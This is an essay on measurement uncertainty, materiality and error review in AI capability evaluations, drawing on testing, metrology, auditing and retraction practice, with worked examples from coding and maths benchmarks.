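Suppose the evaluator's client has to decide whether to act, for example by adding safeguards to a model. The decision depends on how bad each kind of error would be, as well as on whether the probability is 35% or 59%. Let q be the probability that the model's true performance is above the threshold. Let F be the loss from a false alarm (acting when true performance is below the threshold) and M the loss from a miss (not acting when it is above).

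Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q)F. Not acting is a mistake with probability q, so its expected cost is qM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − q)F < qM, which rearranges to:

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The three probabilities for the coding tasks are 35%, 47% and 59%, so the client should act in all three cases. The corrections reverse the verdict without changing the right decision. With that weighting, the larger mistake was not a marker's error but the decision to treat 21.24 as reassuring in the first place.

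If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and the second correction does change the decision. The two corrections together change it only if a miss is between about 0.7 and 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody can say exactly how bad each mistake is when the ability in question is dangerous, but the client needs only a rough comparison. Anyone who thinks a miss is at least twice as bad should act at 21.24 without waiting for the corrections.

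The result depends on the assumptions. If the standard error were half as large, the three probabilities would be 23%, 44% and 67%, all still above 20%. If the question were about these 45 tasks alone, the first probability would be at most 12%, so the client would act only after a correction. The same score would also give a higher probability if the evaluator already had good reason to expect a pass rate above half, and a lower one if they expected a much lower rate.

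### How often the verdict is right

Exam researchers use two measures of how far to trust a verdict. Classification accuracy is the share of test takers who get the verdict their true level of performance deserves. Classification consistency is the share who would get the same verdict on two equivalent tests. Both fall sharply near a pass mark, so a test that sorts most people well can still do badly with those close to the mark.

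If a model's true pass rate is exactly 47.2%, it would score below the threshold, which is the right verdict, about 65% of the time on a fresh set of 45 similar tasks. Two such tests would give the same verdict only 54% of the time (both below, 0.65², plus both above, 0.35²), barely more often than two coin tosses would match (50%). For a model with a true pass rate of two-thirds, or 30 tasks out of 45, the test would give the right verdict 99% of the time, and two tests would give the same verdict 98% of the time.

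When correcting one item can reverse a verdict, a fresh test could usually have reversed it too. For someone who relied on the original conclusion, knowing how close the score was to the threshold may matter more than knowing about the faulty item.

### Guard bands

Laboratories face the same problem when they check whether a voltmeter is accurate enough or whether waste water contains too much mercury. Under the simplest rule OIML describes, called simple acceptance or shared risk, the laboratory compares the measured value directly with the limit. If the result is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%.

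The alternative is a guard band, which is a gap between the legal limit and the value at which the laboratory changes its decision. In OIML's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%, so police who want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only at measured speeds of 107 km/h or more. This guard band protects drivers from wrongful tickets but lets some speeding drivers go. A guard band on the other side of the limit reduces the chance of accepting a bad item but rejects some good ones. Under one international standard for checking manufactured parts, a part passes only if its measurement is inside the limit by at least two standard errors, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad part to 2.3% at most.

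For a rule-out evaluation, a cautious evaluator would put the guard band below the threshold and rule the ability out only if the model scored below the band. Under the cost rule with a cut-off of 20%, the model would have to score below about 19.7 of the 45 tasks, which is 2.8 below the published threshold. With a guard band of two standard errors, as for the manufactured parts, it would have to score below about 16.

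OIML treats the choice of these limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong. Who does the measuring may also matter. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, describes how the World Anti-Doping Agency gives every laboratory the same guard band, regardless of how precise its own measurements are. AI evaluators could do the same. If a regulator restricted a model only when its score was at least two standard errors above the threshold, a developer could make a restriction less likely by running a small, noisy test. A fixed guard band would remove that incentive.

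### The case for applying the threshold strictly

ILAC notes that the same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one, so it expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement. The strict threshold is the simplest rule they could agree on, and outsiders can predict its results. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022) makes it the testing company's default. Unless a standard or a customer requires otherwise, the company reports a pass or a fail at the limit without considering or declaring the measurement uncertainty.

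A strict threshold also prevents bargaining after the fact. Suppose a developer announces a score of 21.24 as "below the threshold" and then learns that the correct score is 23.24. The developer might argue that 23.24 is within the standard error of the threshold and so doesn't count as a crossing. But 21.24 was also within the standard error, and the developer relied on it, so this argument would undermine the original conclusion too.

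Decisions are hard to make predictable again once judgement replaces thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but wrote that the company's process "is breaking down" and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

The best objection to a strict threshold is that it gives a confident verdict even when the evaluator has almost no idea which verdict is right. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, includes an appendix on why simple acceptance criteria alone can't define a valid decision rule. On the 45 coding tasks, a reader applying the threshold strictly would have accepted the result as clear despite a 35% chance that it was wrong.

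Defenders can reply that a strict threshold works well if the test is precise enough. OIML describes a rule for checking instruments that uses simple acceptance only when the expanded uncertainty (two standard errors) is at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed. Defenders can also build caution into the threshold, by setting it at 19.7 rather than 22.5, and then apply it without exceptions. This second defense works only if whoever set the threshold included that caution. A pass rate of 50% may have been chosen because it is a round number, in which case it includes no margin for error.

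Another reply is that a rule should be judged by its results over many cases. OIML distinguishes global risk, the chance that a testing process will make a wrong decision about an item not yet measured, from specific risk, the chance that the decision about a particular measured item is wrong. A strict threshold can have a low global risk if few items are near the limit. This seems a good defence of strict thresholds for a factory that inspects thousands of voltmeters, or for a school system. It is much weaker for a developer that tests a handful of frontier models a year, each of which may be near the threshold because developers tend to write new tests when the old ones become too easy.

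### The case for calling close results undecided

The other position is that an evaluator shouldn't announce a result the evidence doesn't establish. ILAC describes a rule with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The conditional outcomes cover results inside the guard bands on either side of the limit. *Decision Rule*, from Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, uses the same four outcomes and explains that with a conditional pass it is "not possible to state compliance".

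A middle zone is most useful when it triggers more testing. OIML describes a screening test for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not give to livestock but some animals produce naturally. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or above, where it can be 95% sure that the true value is over the limit, and then runs a confirmation test. In Virginia, students who miss the pass mark by 25 points or less can take an expedited retake. The standard error in the state's worked example is 15 points, so the zone covers most students who failed through bad luck.

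A middle zone replaces one arbitrary line with two, but less depends on crossing either of them. If "undecided" means anything within two standard errors of the threshold, it covers scores from about 16 to 29 on the coding test, and a correction that moves a model from 15.5 to 16.5 changes the conclusion just as abruptly as a single line would. However, the model only moves from "ruled out" to "needs more testing", and a further test can show whether the change was justified. The zone can also be narrower if the evaluator sets it by the consequences of a mistake rather than by the convention of two standard errors.

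The more serious objection is that "undecided" doesn't settle whether the developer can release the model in the meantime. If it can proceed as planned, an undecided result has the same effect as a pass, so the rule has to include a default. Anthropic had something close to such a default for Opus 4.6. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report to its higher standard for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult and subjective judgement about whether the model had crossed the line.

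More testing may not settle the question either. If the model kept solving 47.2% of tasks, the evaluator would need about 225 tasks to bring the probability down from 35% to 20%, and nearly 1,300 to put the score two standard errors below the threshold. Running more trials on the same 45 tasks would help little, since most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If the evaluator does retest, it should pool the results rather than let the developer pick the more favorable one. A model whose true pass rate is exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of scoring below it on one test, but a 75% chance of doing so at least once in two, so letting the developer choose would make the evidence worse than a single test.

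The middle zone seems better for inferences about ability, provided the evaluator sets its width, default and retest rule before she sees a score. A strict threshold is better than a middle zone invented afterwards. If the evaluator promised a strict threshold in the report and a correction takes the score over it, she has to reverse the published ruling, even if the probability has risen only from 47% to 59%. She can add that the evidence about the model's ability has barely changed, but she should also admit that it was never strong enough to rule the ability out.

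## How do examinations, accounting and science separate material from immaterial errors?

An evaluator should correct a scoring error whatever its effect. But many corrections leave the verdict unchanged, and she then has to decide whether she needs to tell people who relied on the old score. Examination boards, accountants and journal editors have dealt with this question for much longer than AI evaluators. Some of their rules depend on the size of the error, some on whether it could change a decision, and some on whether it would change a reasonable reader's view of the evidence. These tests often give different results for the same error.

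### Examinations and the decisions that depend on them

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American associations for education research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME), is the main American guide to testing. The 2014 edition counts an error as material if it could change how people interpret a score in a way that matters, for example by affecting whether someone receives a licence or a diploma. The testing organisation should then promptly send a corrected report to everyone it knows might otherwise base a decision on the wrong score, but it doesn't have to do this for a harmless typing mistake.

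The rule sets no minimum size because the importance of a change in points depends on the score scale. ETS (2014), a non-profit that runs many American admissions and licensing tests, notes in its *Standards for Quality and Fairness* that a 10-point change could be immaterial on one scale and amount to several score levels on another.

Jacobson (2004) describes in *Scoring Error Clouds Hiring Of Teachers* how ETS marked essays too strictly between January 2003 and April 2004 in a Praxis exam that 18 states used to license teachers. About 40,000 people took the exam in that period. Honawar (2006) reported in *ETS to Establish Fund for Damages in Teacher-Licensing-Test Mistake* that nearly 27,000 of them received wrong scores. ETS told 4,100 people that they had failed when they had passed. For the other 85% or so, the error changed their score but not whether they passed.

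The 4,100 wrongly failed candidates suffered very different amounts of harm. One Pennsylvania teacher retook the exam and passed, but according to her lawsuit she lost seniority because the delay kept her district from hiring her until a couple of days before the school year began. The school district that includes Las Vegas spent two days checking its files and found four teachers who had lost their jobs over their failing scores. Still, all 4,100 errors were material, because a school relying on the result could have turned any of those candidates away. ETS refunded their fees and agreed to set up an $11.1 million compensation fund. A federal judge gave the settlement final approval in *In re Educational Testing Service Praxis Principles of Learning and Teaching* (2006).

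### Small errors with large effects

The decision test is easy to apply to a licensing exam because everyone uses the score the same way, to see who passed. The SAT, an American college entrance test, has no pass mark, and each college weighs the score as it likes. Scanners misread some students' answers after one October sitting, possibly because damp answer sheets had expanded. The Los Angeles Times' *Stung by SAT Grading Errors, College Board Launches Reform Measures* gives a final count of 4,411 students whose scores were too low, slightly less than 1% of the 495,000 who took the test.

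Most of the errors were also small. *SAT Glitches Prompt Broader Testing Worries* (Honawar, 2006) reported that about 83% of the corrected scores rose by 10 to 40 points, on a test scored out of 2,400. Even so, Rutgers University admitted seven students after their scores changed and gave scholarships to two more. The Los Angeles Times' *October SAT Scores Were False for 4,000 Students* described another student for whom a 10-point correction made no difference, because her best score came from an earlier sitting.

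The College Board, which owns the SAT, could not have determined by itself for which of these students the error was material, because it didn't know how each college would use the scores. Tennessee had a similar problem with its school tests. Bauman and Kebede reported that about 1,700 corrected scores changed whether a student had passed. But several districts had left the raw scores out of report cards, so the errors could not have affected grades there.

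AI evaluations are in between. A developer may have a threshold that determines which safeguards a model needs, so it can work out how a correction affects that decision. It knows much less about how customers, regulators and other researchers use the same score. The practical answer is to publish even small corrections where those readers will see them, so they can judge the effect on their own decisions.

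An error of one point, the smallest possible, gave hundreds of Nevada students the wrong result in 2002. A programmer at the testing company Harcourt set the pass line for a state mathematics test at 42 correct answers instead of 41, and 736 students who had passed were told they had failed. All of them must have answered exactly 41 questions correctly. The markers had scored every item properly, but the error had the same effect as wrongly taking one point from each of these students.

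An average can also hide an error's effect. In 1999, a programming mistake made percentile rankings on the TerraNova school test too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top. *More Errors Are Seen In the Scoring of Tests, Boston Researchers Say* (Galley, 2003) reported that the mistake led to incorrect scores for roughly 250,000 students in six states. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean even when they change individual students' scores a lot. The same can happen when an AI report gives one total for several skills. If one wrong mark raises the model's chemistry score and another lowers its biology score by the same amount, the total is still right, but any conclusion about either subject may be wrong.

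### When the marking is merely strict

The Praxis error was in the marking, not the answer key. ETS's spokesman said the examiners had marked more rigorously than usual, although the scoring guidelines hadn't changed, and attributed this to "the variability of human grading".

This makes the error hard to find by checking one essay at a time. If careful examiners could reasonably give an essay either four points or five, a mark of four is not a mistake. But if examiners choose the lower mark nearly every time, many people who would normally have narrowly passed will fail.

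When someone asks for a review of a single mark, the reviewer can either replace it with the mark she would have given, or change it only if no reasonable marker following the scoring guide could have given it. The first approach gives a second chance at a favourable judgement only to people who ask for a review.

The advantage can be large. Suppose a model takes the invented 20-item test with a pass mark of 14. It clearly passes 12 items, clearly fails four, and gives borderline answers to the other four. Half of all reasonable markers would pass each borderline answer. The model needs to pass at least two of these four, and its chance of doing so is about 69%. If the developer can send every borderline fail to a second marker, who decides independently, the chance of passing each borderline answer rises to 75%. The model's chance of passing the test then rises to about 95%, even though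 no marker has made a mistake and the model has not improved.

The stricter review rule prevents this, but it also means that two people can hand in equally good work and one can pass while the other fails, without either result counting as an error. Supporters of such a rule have to argue that giving everyone one reasonable judgement is fairer than giving some people two. The argument also holds for AI evaluations, because without such a rule the published score would depend on how persistently the developer complained.

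The stricter rule could also have missed the Praxis error, if each essay's mark was defensible on its own. ETS staff had noticed unusually low scores in two sittings but thought there were reasonable explanations. Tes' *Damages for thousands of unfairly-failed staff* reports that the errors emerged only after outside education officials challenged the scores. An evaluator can catch this kind of drift in human or language-model markers by comparing their average mark with the average that trusted markers give the same answers.

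### Who has a claim to the correct result

The October SAT errors also gave some students scores that were too high. Honawar puts the number at 600. The Sun Journal reported that the College Board would not lower those scores, and that several people, including a school guidance counsellor, questioned the decision. In an earlier case, the Board had corrected scores downwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Grading Errors on SAT Tests May Cost Some College Hopefuls* describes two subject tests that were scored without the required quarter-point deduction for a wrong answer. Some students received up to 100 points too many, and the Board said it would send corrected scores to colleges.

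The best argument for leaving a high score alone is that the student did nothing wrong and may have made plans based on it. The argument against is that other applicants are competing for the same places. Both arguments concern what the testing organisation owes to particular people.

A model has no such claim, because it hasn't turned down another job on the basis of its score. An evaluator therefore has no reason to be more lenient with errors in the model's favour than with errors against it. The developer does have an interest in the result, since a wrong fail might delay a product, but that interest doesn't justify leaving a wrong pass in place.

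Licensing exams are a better comparison for dangerous-capability tests than college admissions. They exist mainly to protect the public from practitioners who lack the necessary competence (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025, *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*), so a wrong pass can harm people who never took the exam. A mistake in a dangerous-capability test can also harm the public, although the harmful mistake there is concluding that a model lacks an ability it has.

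Fairness between candidates also applies when a report compares several models. Allalouf advises testers to correct a mistake immediately and consider its consequences for all examinees. If one developer shows that an item is faulty, the evaluator should recheck that item for every model in the comparison.

Retests are also easier for models than for people. ETS's standards mention revised scores or a retest as possible remedies for a flawed test. A teacher has to prepare again and wait for another sitting, while an evaluator can often rerun the same model within days. But a retest can't undo decisions people made in the meantime, as the Pennsylvania teacher found.

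### Why accountants rejected a percentage rule

Accountants have often used a rule of thumb that an error below about 5% is immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, rejected exclusive reliance on such rules. The bulletin describes a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%. The company and its auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no figure is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff replied that they may not assume this from the percentage alone. It can be a first step, but the company also has to consider the effects of the errors.

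A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit. If a company with $500 million in sales loses $1 million but reports a profit of $1 million, the error is only 0.4% of sales, but investors will think the business makes money. A small error may also be material if it hides a broken loan condition. Suppose a bank requires a borrower to keep its debt below three times its annual earnings. With $300 million of debt and $99 million of earnings, the ratio is 3.03, so the company has broken the condition. If it reports earnings of $101 million, the ratio appears to be 2.97. The error is about 2%, but it could stop the bank from demanding its money back.

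The loan condition is much like a threshold in an AI developer's safety policy. In both cases, someone has promised to act when a number crosses a line, so a small error near the line can prevent the action. The bulletin also lists errors that hide a change in a trend. Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor so narrowly on Anthropic's machine-learning research tasks that a 1.5% error in its score would be enough to reverse their order.

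Another of the bulletin's questions is whether the wrong figure could be measured precisely or only estimated. A company can count its cash exactly but can only estimate how many customers will fail to pay. A wrong answer key resembles miscounted cash, while a disputed mark for a half-finished research task is closer to an estimate.

The bulletin also warns companies against deliberately leaving small errors in their accounts to make their earnings look better. This seems a good rule for AI developers too. If a developer knows about a scoring error in its favour and leaves it uncorrected because it is small, readers have a reason to distrust its other scores.

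In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It rejected a test based on what a shareholder *might* consider important, partly because that test would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivial information. The word "could" in the examination standards sets a lower bar. For AI evaluations, a low bar seems right for publishing a correction, which takes little effort, and a higher one for a prominent warning that readers should stop relying on a result.

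Accountants can apply their test by imagining a reasonable investor, because most investors care about what a company is worth, even if they otherwise want different things. A reasonable reader of an AI report is harder to imagine, because a biosecurity official and a company buying a coding assistant may read the same report for completely different reasons. An evaluator therefore has to name the reader she has in mind before she calls an error immaterial.

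She should also be wary of judging her own errors. In a 2022 statement on materiality, Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned that some companies' analyses seemed biased towards finding that an error was not material. Companies had reasons to want that answer, such as protecting their reputation or their executives' pay. AI developers that score their own models have similar reasons. (Auditors also add small errors together, which matters when one error suggests that there are others.)

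### Correction or retraction

Science journals judge an error by whether the paper's main findings are still reliable. In its retraction guidelines, the Committee on Publication Ethics advises journal editors to consider retracting a paper if there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, whether because of misconduct or an honest mistake. If the main findings still hold, a correction is usually enough.

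A simple, honest mistake can reverse a paper's conclusion. In 2018, Aboumatar, Naqibuddin and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* of a support programme for people with a chronic lung disease. They reported that patients in the programme needed less hospital and emergency care. They later found that they had swapped the codes for the two groups, and that patients in the programme had needed more. The journal retracted the paper and replaced it with a corrected version. A similar error in a scored test would be an answer key with right and wrong answers swapped.

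An error can also weaken a paper's conclusion while hardly changing its numbers. Estruch, Ros and colleagues reported in *Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease with a Mediterranean Diet* (2013) that the diet reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by about 30%. They later learned that some participants had not been randomly assigned to their diets. In 2018, they retracted the paper and published a new analysis with almost the same estimate but more cautious wording. Random assignment allows researchers to say that a diet caused a difference, so its partial failure weakened the conclusion.

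The AI equivalent is a model that may have looked up some of the answers. Even if a review leaves its score unchanged, the score can become weaker evidence that the model has the skill.

Retracting the whole document suits AI reports less well than research papers. A paper usually has a few main findings, whereas a developer's report on a new model may contain hundreds of results. One reversed verdict is a good reason to withdraw the claim that depended on it and any overall conclusion that needed that claim, but not unrelated results.

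### How many errors cross the line?

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) measured how often reporting errors change a verdict in psychology. In *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology (1985–2013)*, they used a program called statcheck to search papers from eight major journals. Psychologists usually report a P-value with the test statistic and degrees of freedom used to calculate it. Statcheck recalculates the P-value from those two numbers and checks whether it matches the reported one.

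Suppose a paper reports a t-statistic of 2.50 with 28 degrees of freedom and a P-value of 0.01. The correct P-value is about 0.02, so the numbers are inconsistent, but the result is significant either way at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the t-statistic is instead 1.95 and the paper reports a P-value of 0.03, the correct value is about 0.06, so the result is no longer significant. Nuijten and colleagues called the second kind of error a gross inconsistency.

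| | Any inconsistency | Gross inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 258,105 results | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Share of the 16,695 papers with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

About one in seven inconsistent results crossed the significance threshold, and about 15% of wrong Praxis scores produced a wrong fail. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because each share depends on how large the errors are and how many results lie near the threshold.

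A gross inconsistency changes whether one test is statistically significant, which may or may not affect the paper's conclusion. The papers contained about 15 results each on average, and some were probably minor. Statcheck can't identify which number is wrong. If the author copied the t-statistic incorrectly, the original P-value may be right. An evaluator still has to read the paper to find out whether the error matters.

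Gross inconsistencies were more common among results that the papers reported as significant. Nuijten and colleagues noted that this could indicate a bias towards significant results. This may be because researchers check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, and AI developers could easily do the same.

Automatic checks like this would work for some AI results. A program could recalculate a percentage from the number of items passed, or flag an average that doesn't fit the stated number of runs, like the one for Opus 4.6's coding tasks. But the program could not detect a wrong answer key, because the total would still match the wrong marks.

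### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the three tests to four errors. The last row is the hypothetical regrade of one of Opus 4.6's 45 coding tasks.

| Error | Size | Effect on a decision | Effect on a reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's pass line was too high | One question | 736 students wrongly failed | Almost none on how much each student seemed to know |
| One SAT score was too low | 10 points out of 2,400 | None, because an earlier score was better | Very small |
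| Some people in the diet trial were not randomly assigned | Almost no change in the estimate | Unclear | Weaker grounds for saying that the diet caused the benefit |
| One coding task was wrongly failed | 1 task out of 45 | None under the 50% threshold | The probability that the true pass rate is above half rises from 35% to 47% |

A reviewer who judged errors by size alone would dismiss those in Nevada and in the diet trial. Size still helps reviewers decide which errors to examine first, and it matters more when readers use a score as a measurement rather than as a pass-or-fail result.

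The decision test works well in Nevada because there was one fixed rule and everyone affected by it could find out the right result. It is harder to apply to the coding task because people may use different thresholds. The error is immaterial to a developer that follows the 50% threshold, since the correction would not change its decision. But someone who thinks a miss is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability passes 40%, so the error is material to her because correcting it would change her decision.

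The judgement test can detect this, and it also covers conclusions that depend on several kinds of evidence. But a developer can nearly always say that a correction left its overall judgement unchanged. Anthropic said something similar about the scoring problems in its tests of low-level code. Outsiders can hardly check such a claim unless the original report showed which results the conclusion depended on and how much each one counted.

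## When does one scoring error call for a review of the rest?

An evaluator who finds a wrongly scored item should check other items whenever the cause of the error could have affected them. Correcting the first error may not change the verdict, but correcting a dozen more like it could. How far she needs to look depends mostly on what caused the error and how many more errors would reverse the verdict.

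### One cause, many wrong marks

The correct answer to one question in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, is $7. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found that the grading program marked "$7" right and "$7.00" wrong. On its own, this error could lower a model's score by one point out of 997. But the same program graded all the other questions. The researchers reviewed the first 100 and judged about 30 invalid, roughly 28 of them because of the grading rather than the question or the answer key.

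Auditors of company accounts have rules for this situation. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) warns that an error may not be isolated, especially if it came from a breakdown in the company's internal checks or from a bad assumption that the company applied widely. In an AI test, the equivalents would be an answer key that nobody double-checked and a grading program that mishandles a common format.

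The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), a companion standard on sampling, suggests that when errors share a feature, the auditor may find and check every item with that feature. An evaluator who found the popsicle error could regrade the saved answers to every question about money. If the faulty item was one of 15 by the same question writer, she could check the other 14 first.

### Projecting from a random sample

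Often the cause of the error is unknown, and the evaluator has to estimate how many others there are. Auditors do this by checking a sample in which every item had a chance of selection, then projecting the errors they find to the full set of items.

Suppose a test has 200 items. The evaluator picks 20 at random, checks their marks and finds one wrong. That is 5% of the sample, and 5% of 200 items is 10, so her best estimate is that the test contains 10 wrong marks. The estimate is rough because the sample is small. For an upper limit, she can look for the error rate p at which a sample of 20 would contain no more than one error only 5% of the time:

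(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 21.6%, or 43 of the 200 items. The formula treats the 200 items as a sample from a much larger set, and correcting for this lowers the limit to 41. So there are probably about nine errors besides the one she found, but there could be 40.

If a model passed the test by six items and one of its passing marks was wrong, correcting that mark leaves it five items clear. Ten such errors would put it below the threshold. But an evaluator who projects ten errors from a sample shouldn't just subtract ten points. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) notes that a projection gives a broad view of the scale of the errors but may not be enough to determine what figure to record. When the projected error is larger than the auditor can tolerate, the sample no longer gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion, and the auditor has to test more or ask the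 company to investigate. In a threshold-based evaluation, the tolerable error is the margin by which the model passed, which is six items in this example.

The FRC lets an auditor treat an error as a one-off and leave it out of the projection only in "extremely rare" cases, and only after extra checks have given the auditor a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the remaining items. The FRC also counts a sampled item as an error if the auditor can't check it, perhaps because the company has lost the paperwork, and has no suitable alternative check. Under the same rule, an evaluator who has deleted a model's responses would have to treat the marks for those responses as wrong, which is a good reason to keep the responses.

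### How large a sample is enough?

The evaluator can also use the margin to decide how many items to check. The table shows how many of the 200 items she would have to check at random, finding no errors, to be 95% confident that the test contains too few errors to reverse the verdict. Only errors whose correction would move the score toward the opposite verdict count.

| Errors needed to reverse the verdict | Items to check, with no errors found |
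|---|---|
| 20 | 27 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 155 |

Checking a small sample of items is enough when a model's score is far from the threshold. When the score is within two items of the threshold, a reviewer would have to check more than three-quarters of the test, and might as well check all of it. For most short tests, the reviewer might as well check every item, however far the score is from the threshold.

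### Small errors that add up

Auditors keep a running list of the errors they find. The FRC lets them leave out only errors that are "clearly trivial", which is not the same as immaterial. Such errors are far smaller than material ones and have no consequences even in combination with others. An auditor who isn't sure whether an error is clearly trivial has to list it. When the total gets close to the level that counts as material, the auditor must reconsider the audit plan, because undiscovered errors could push the total above that level.

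Suppose a model scored 17 on the invented 20-item test, where the pass mark is 14. Over the next year, the evaluator discovers, one at a time, four items wrongly marked as passes. If she subtracts each error separately from the published score, she will conclude each time that the corrected score is 16, which is still a pass, and that she needn't do anything. Together, the four errors reduce the score to 13, which is below the pass mark.

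The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* deals with a similar habit. According to Compliance Week, companies used two methods to measure errors that had built up over several years. The "rollover" method counted only the error in the current year's income, while the "iron curtain" method counted the whole error in the current balance sheet. If a company overvalues its assets by another $1 million every year for five years, the fifth-year error is $1 million under the rollover method and $5 million under the iron curtain method.

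The second method would have caught the evaluator's mistake, but it can miss an error in a single year's profit. If the company removes the entire $5 million in year six, that year's profit will be $5 million too low, and the iron curtain approach may not count this as an error. The SEC staff therefore rejected relying on either approach alone. An evaluator can make the same mistake if she fixes old scoring errors when she tests a new model but leaves the previous model's score unchanged. The difference between the two scores will then partly reflect the corrections, and readers may mistake it for a change in ability.

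### Errors that somebody reports

Many scoring errors come to light because somebody complains. Suppose a developer reports that item 37 in a 200-item evaluation is scored wrong, and the evaluator agrees. She has checked one item and found one error, but she can't project that error rate to all 200 items, since the developer reported item 37 because it was wrong.

The complaint doesn't show that errors are rare either. If the developer checked all 200 items carefully and found only one error, the total is probably close to one, but if the developer stopped after three items, the total could be very high. ISCA, Singapore's institute of accountants, reminds auditors that picking out unusual or high-value items is different from sampling. Doing so is a good way to find errors, but the results don't represent the rest of the accounts.

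The evaluator should ask the developer how many items it checked and how it chose them. She should also look for the cause of the error and, if that doesn't settle the matter, draw her own random sample. If the developer says it checked all 100 items its model failed and found five errors, that is useful but covers only the failures. The FRC applies the same limit to auditors who divide accounts into groups. They can project the errors from one group only to that group, and need other evidence about the rest.

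### Rechecking only the failures

A developer has an incentive to check its model's failures but not its passes. This one-sided review can produce a wrong verdict even if every correction is right.

Suppose a model is marked right on 100 of 200 items, or 50%, and the threshold is 51%. The markers wrongly failed five correct answers and wrongly passed five incorrect ones. These mistakes cancel out, so the true score is also 50% and the model should not pass. The developer then rechecks only the 100 failures, finds the five correct answers and asks for the points. The score rises to 105 out of 200, or 52.5%, and the model passes. Five marking mistakes remain instead of ten, but the score is now 2.5 percentage points too high.

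Errors in opposite directions can be common in practice. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems, to produce Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that an automatic judge could not mark properly, such as those that ask for a proof or refer to a missing picture. Two language models then marked the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. They were GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, which the creators of Omni-MATH had trained for the purpose.

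The choice of judge changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro came third out of five models under Omni-Judge, with 83.4%, and first under GPT-5 mini, with 89.9%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 87% under both.

GPT-5's scores were also close, at 83.5% under Omni-Judge and 84.5% under GPT-5 mini. The gap was about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338. GPT-5 mini must therefore have passed about 191 answers that Omni-Judge failed, and failed about 147 that Omni-Judge passed. If GPT-5 mini had rechecked only the answers that Omni-Judge failed, GPT-5's score would have risen to about 88%, compared with 84.5% when GPT-5 mini marked every answer.

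Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. In 14 of them, the problem or its answer key was faulty. With those excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. This rate applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed. The mathematicians didn't sample answers on which the judges agreed, and both judges can make the same mistake.

The one good use for a one-sided review is to confirm the verdict of a rule-out evaluation by rechecking only the failures. If the model is still below the threshold after the evaluator has corrected every wrong fail, the verdict is safe, because correcting any wrong passes would only lower the score further. But if the corrections take the model over the threshold, she has to recheck the passes before she can decide which side it belongs on.

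### An audit of every problem

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it developed with funding from OpenAI. After fixing two problems in January 2026, it began to review the whole set with the help of AI. A notice dated 11 May in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch promised corrected scores once people had checked the flags.

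The new version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The review covered the entire set, so this figure is not extrapolated from a sample, but it leaves out any errors the reviewers missed.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* collects Epoch posts reporting that scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Corrections to a maths answer key should mostly raise scores, because a correct answer won't match a wrong key and an incorrect one is unlikely to repeat the key's mistake. Wrong fails are therefore much more common than wrong passes on this kind of test, so a one-sided review would do less damage than usual.

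Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reported that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, rose from roughly 35% to 72.5%. It attributed the rise to correct answers that the old version had marked wrong. If the figures are right, that can't be the whole explanation. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Even if the model had failed all 19 and then gained a point for each of the 12, its score would have risen only to about 70%. A new run or different settings may explain the rest.

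Although the ranking stayed stable, the update could have changed a conclusion based on a fixed threshold. Errors that lower every model's score by a similar amount don't change the order, but with a threshold of 50% on Tier 4, GPT-5.5 would have failed before the update and passed after it.

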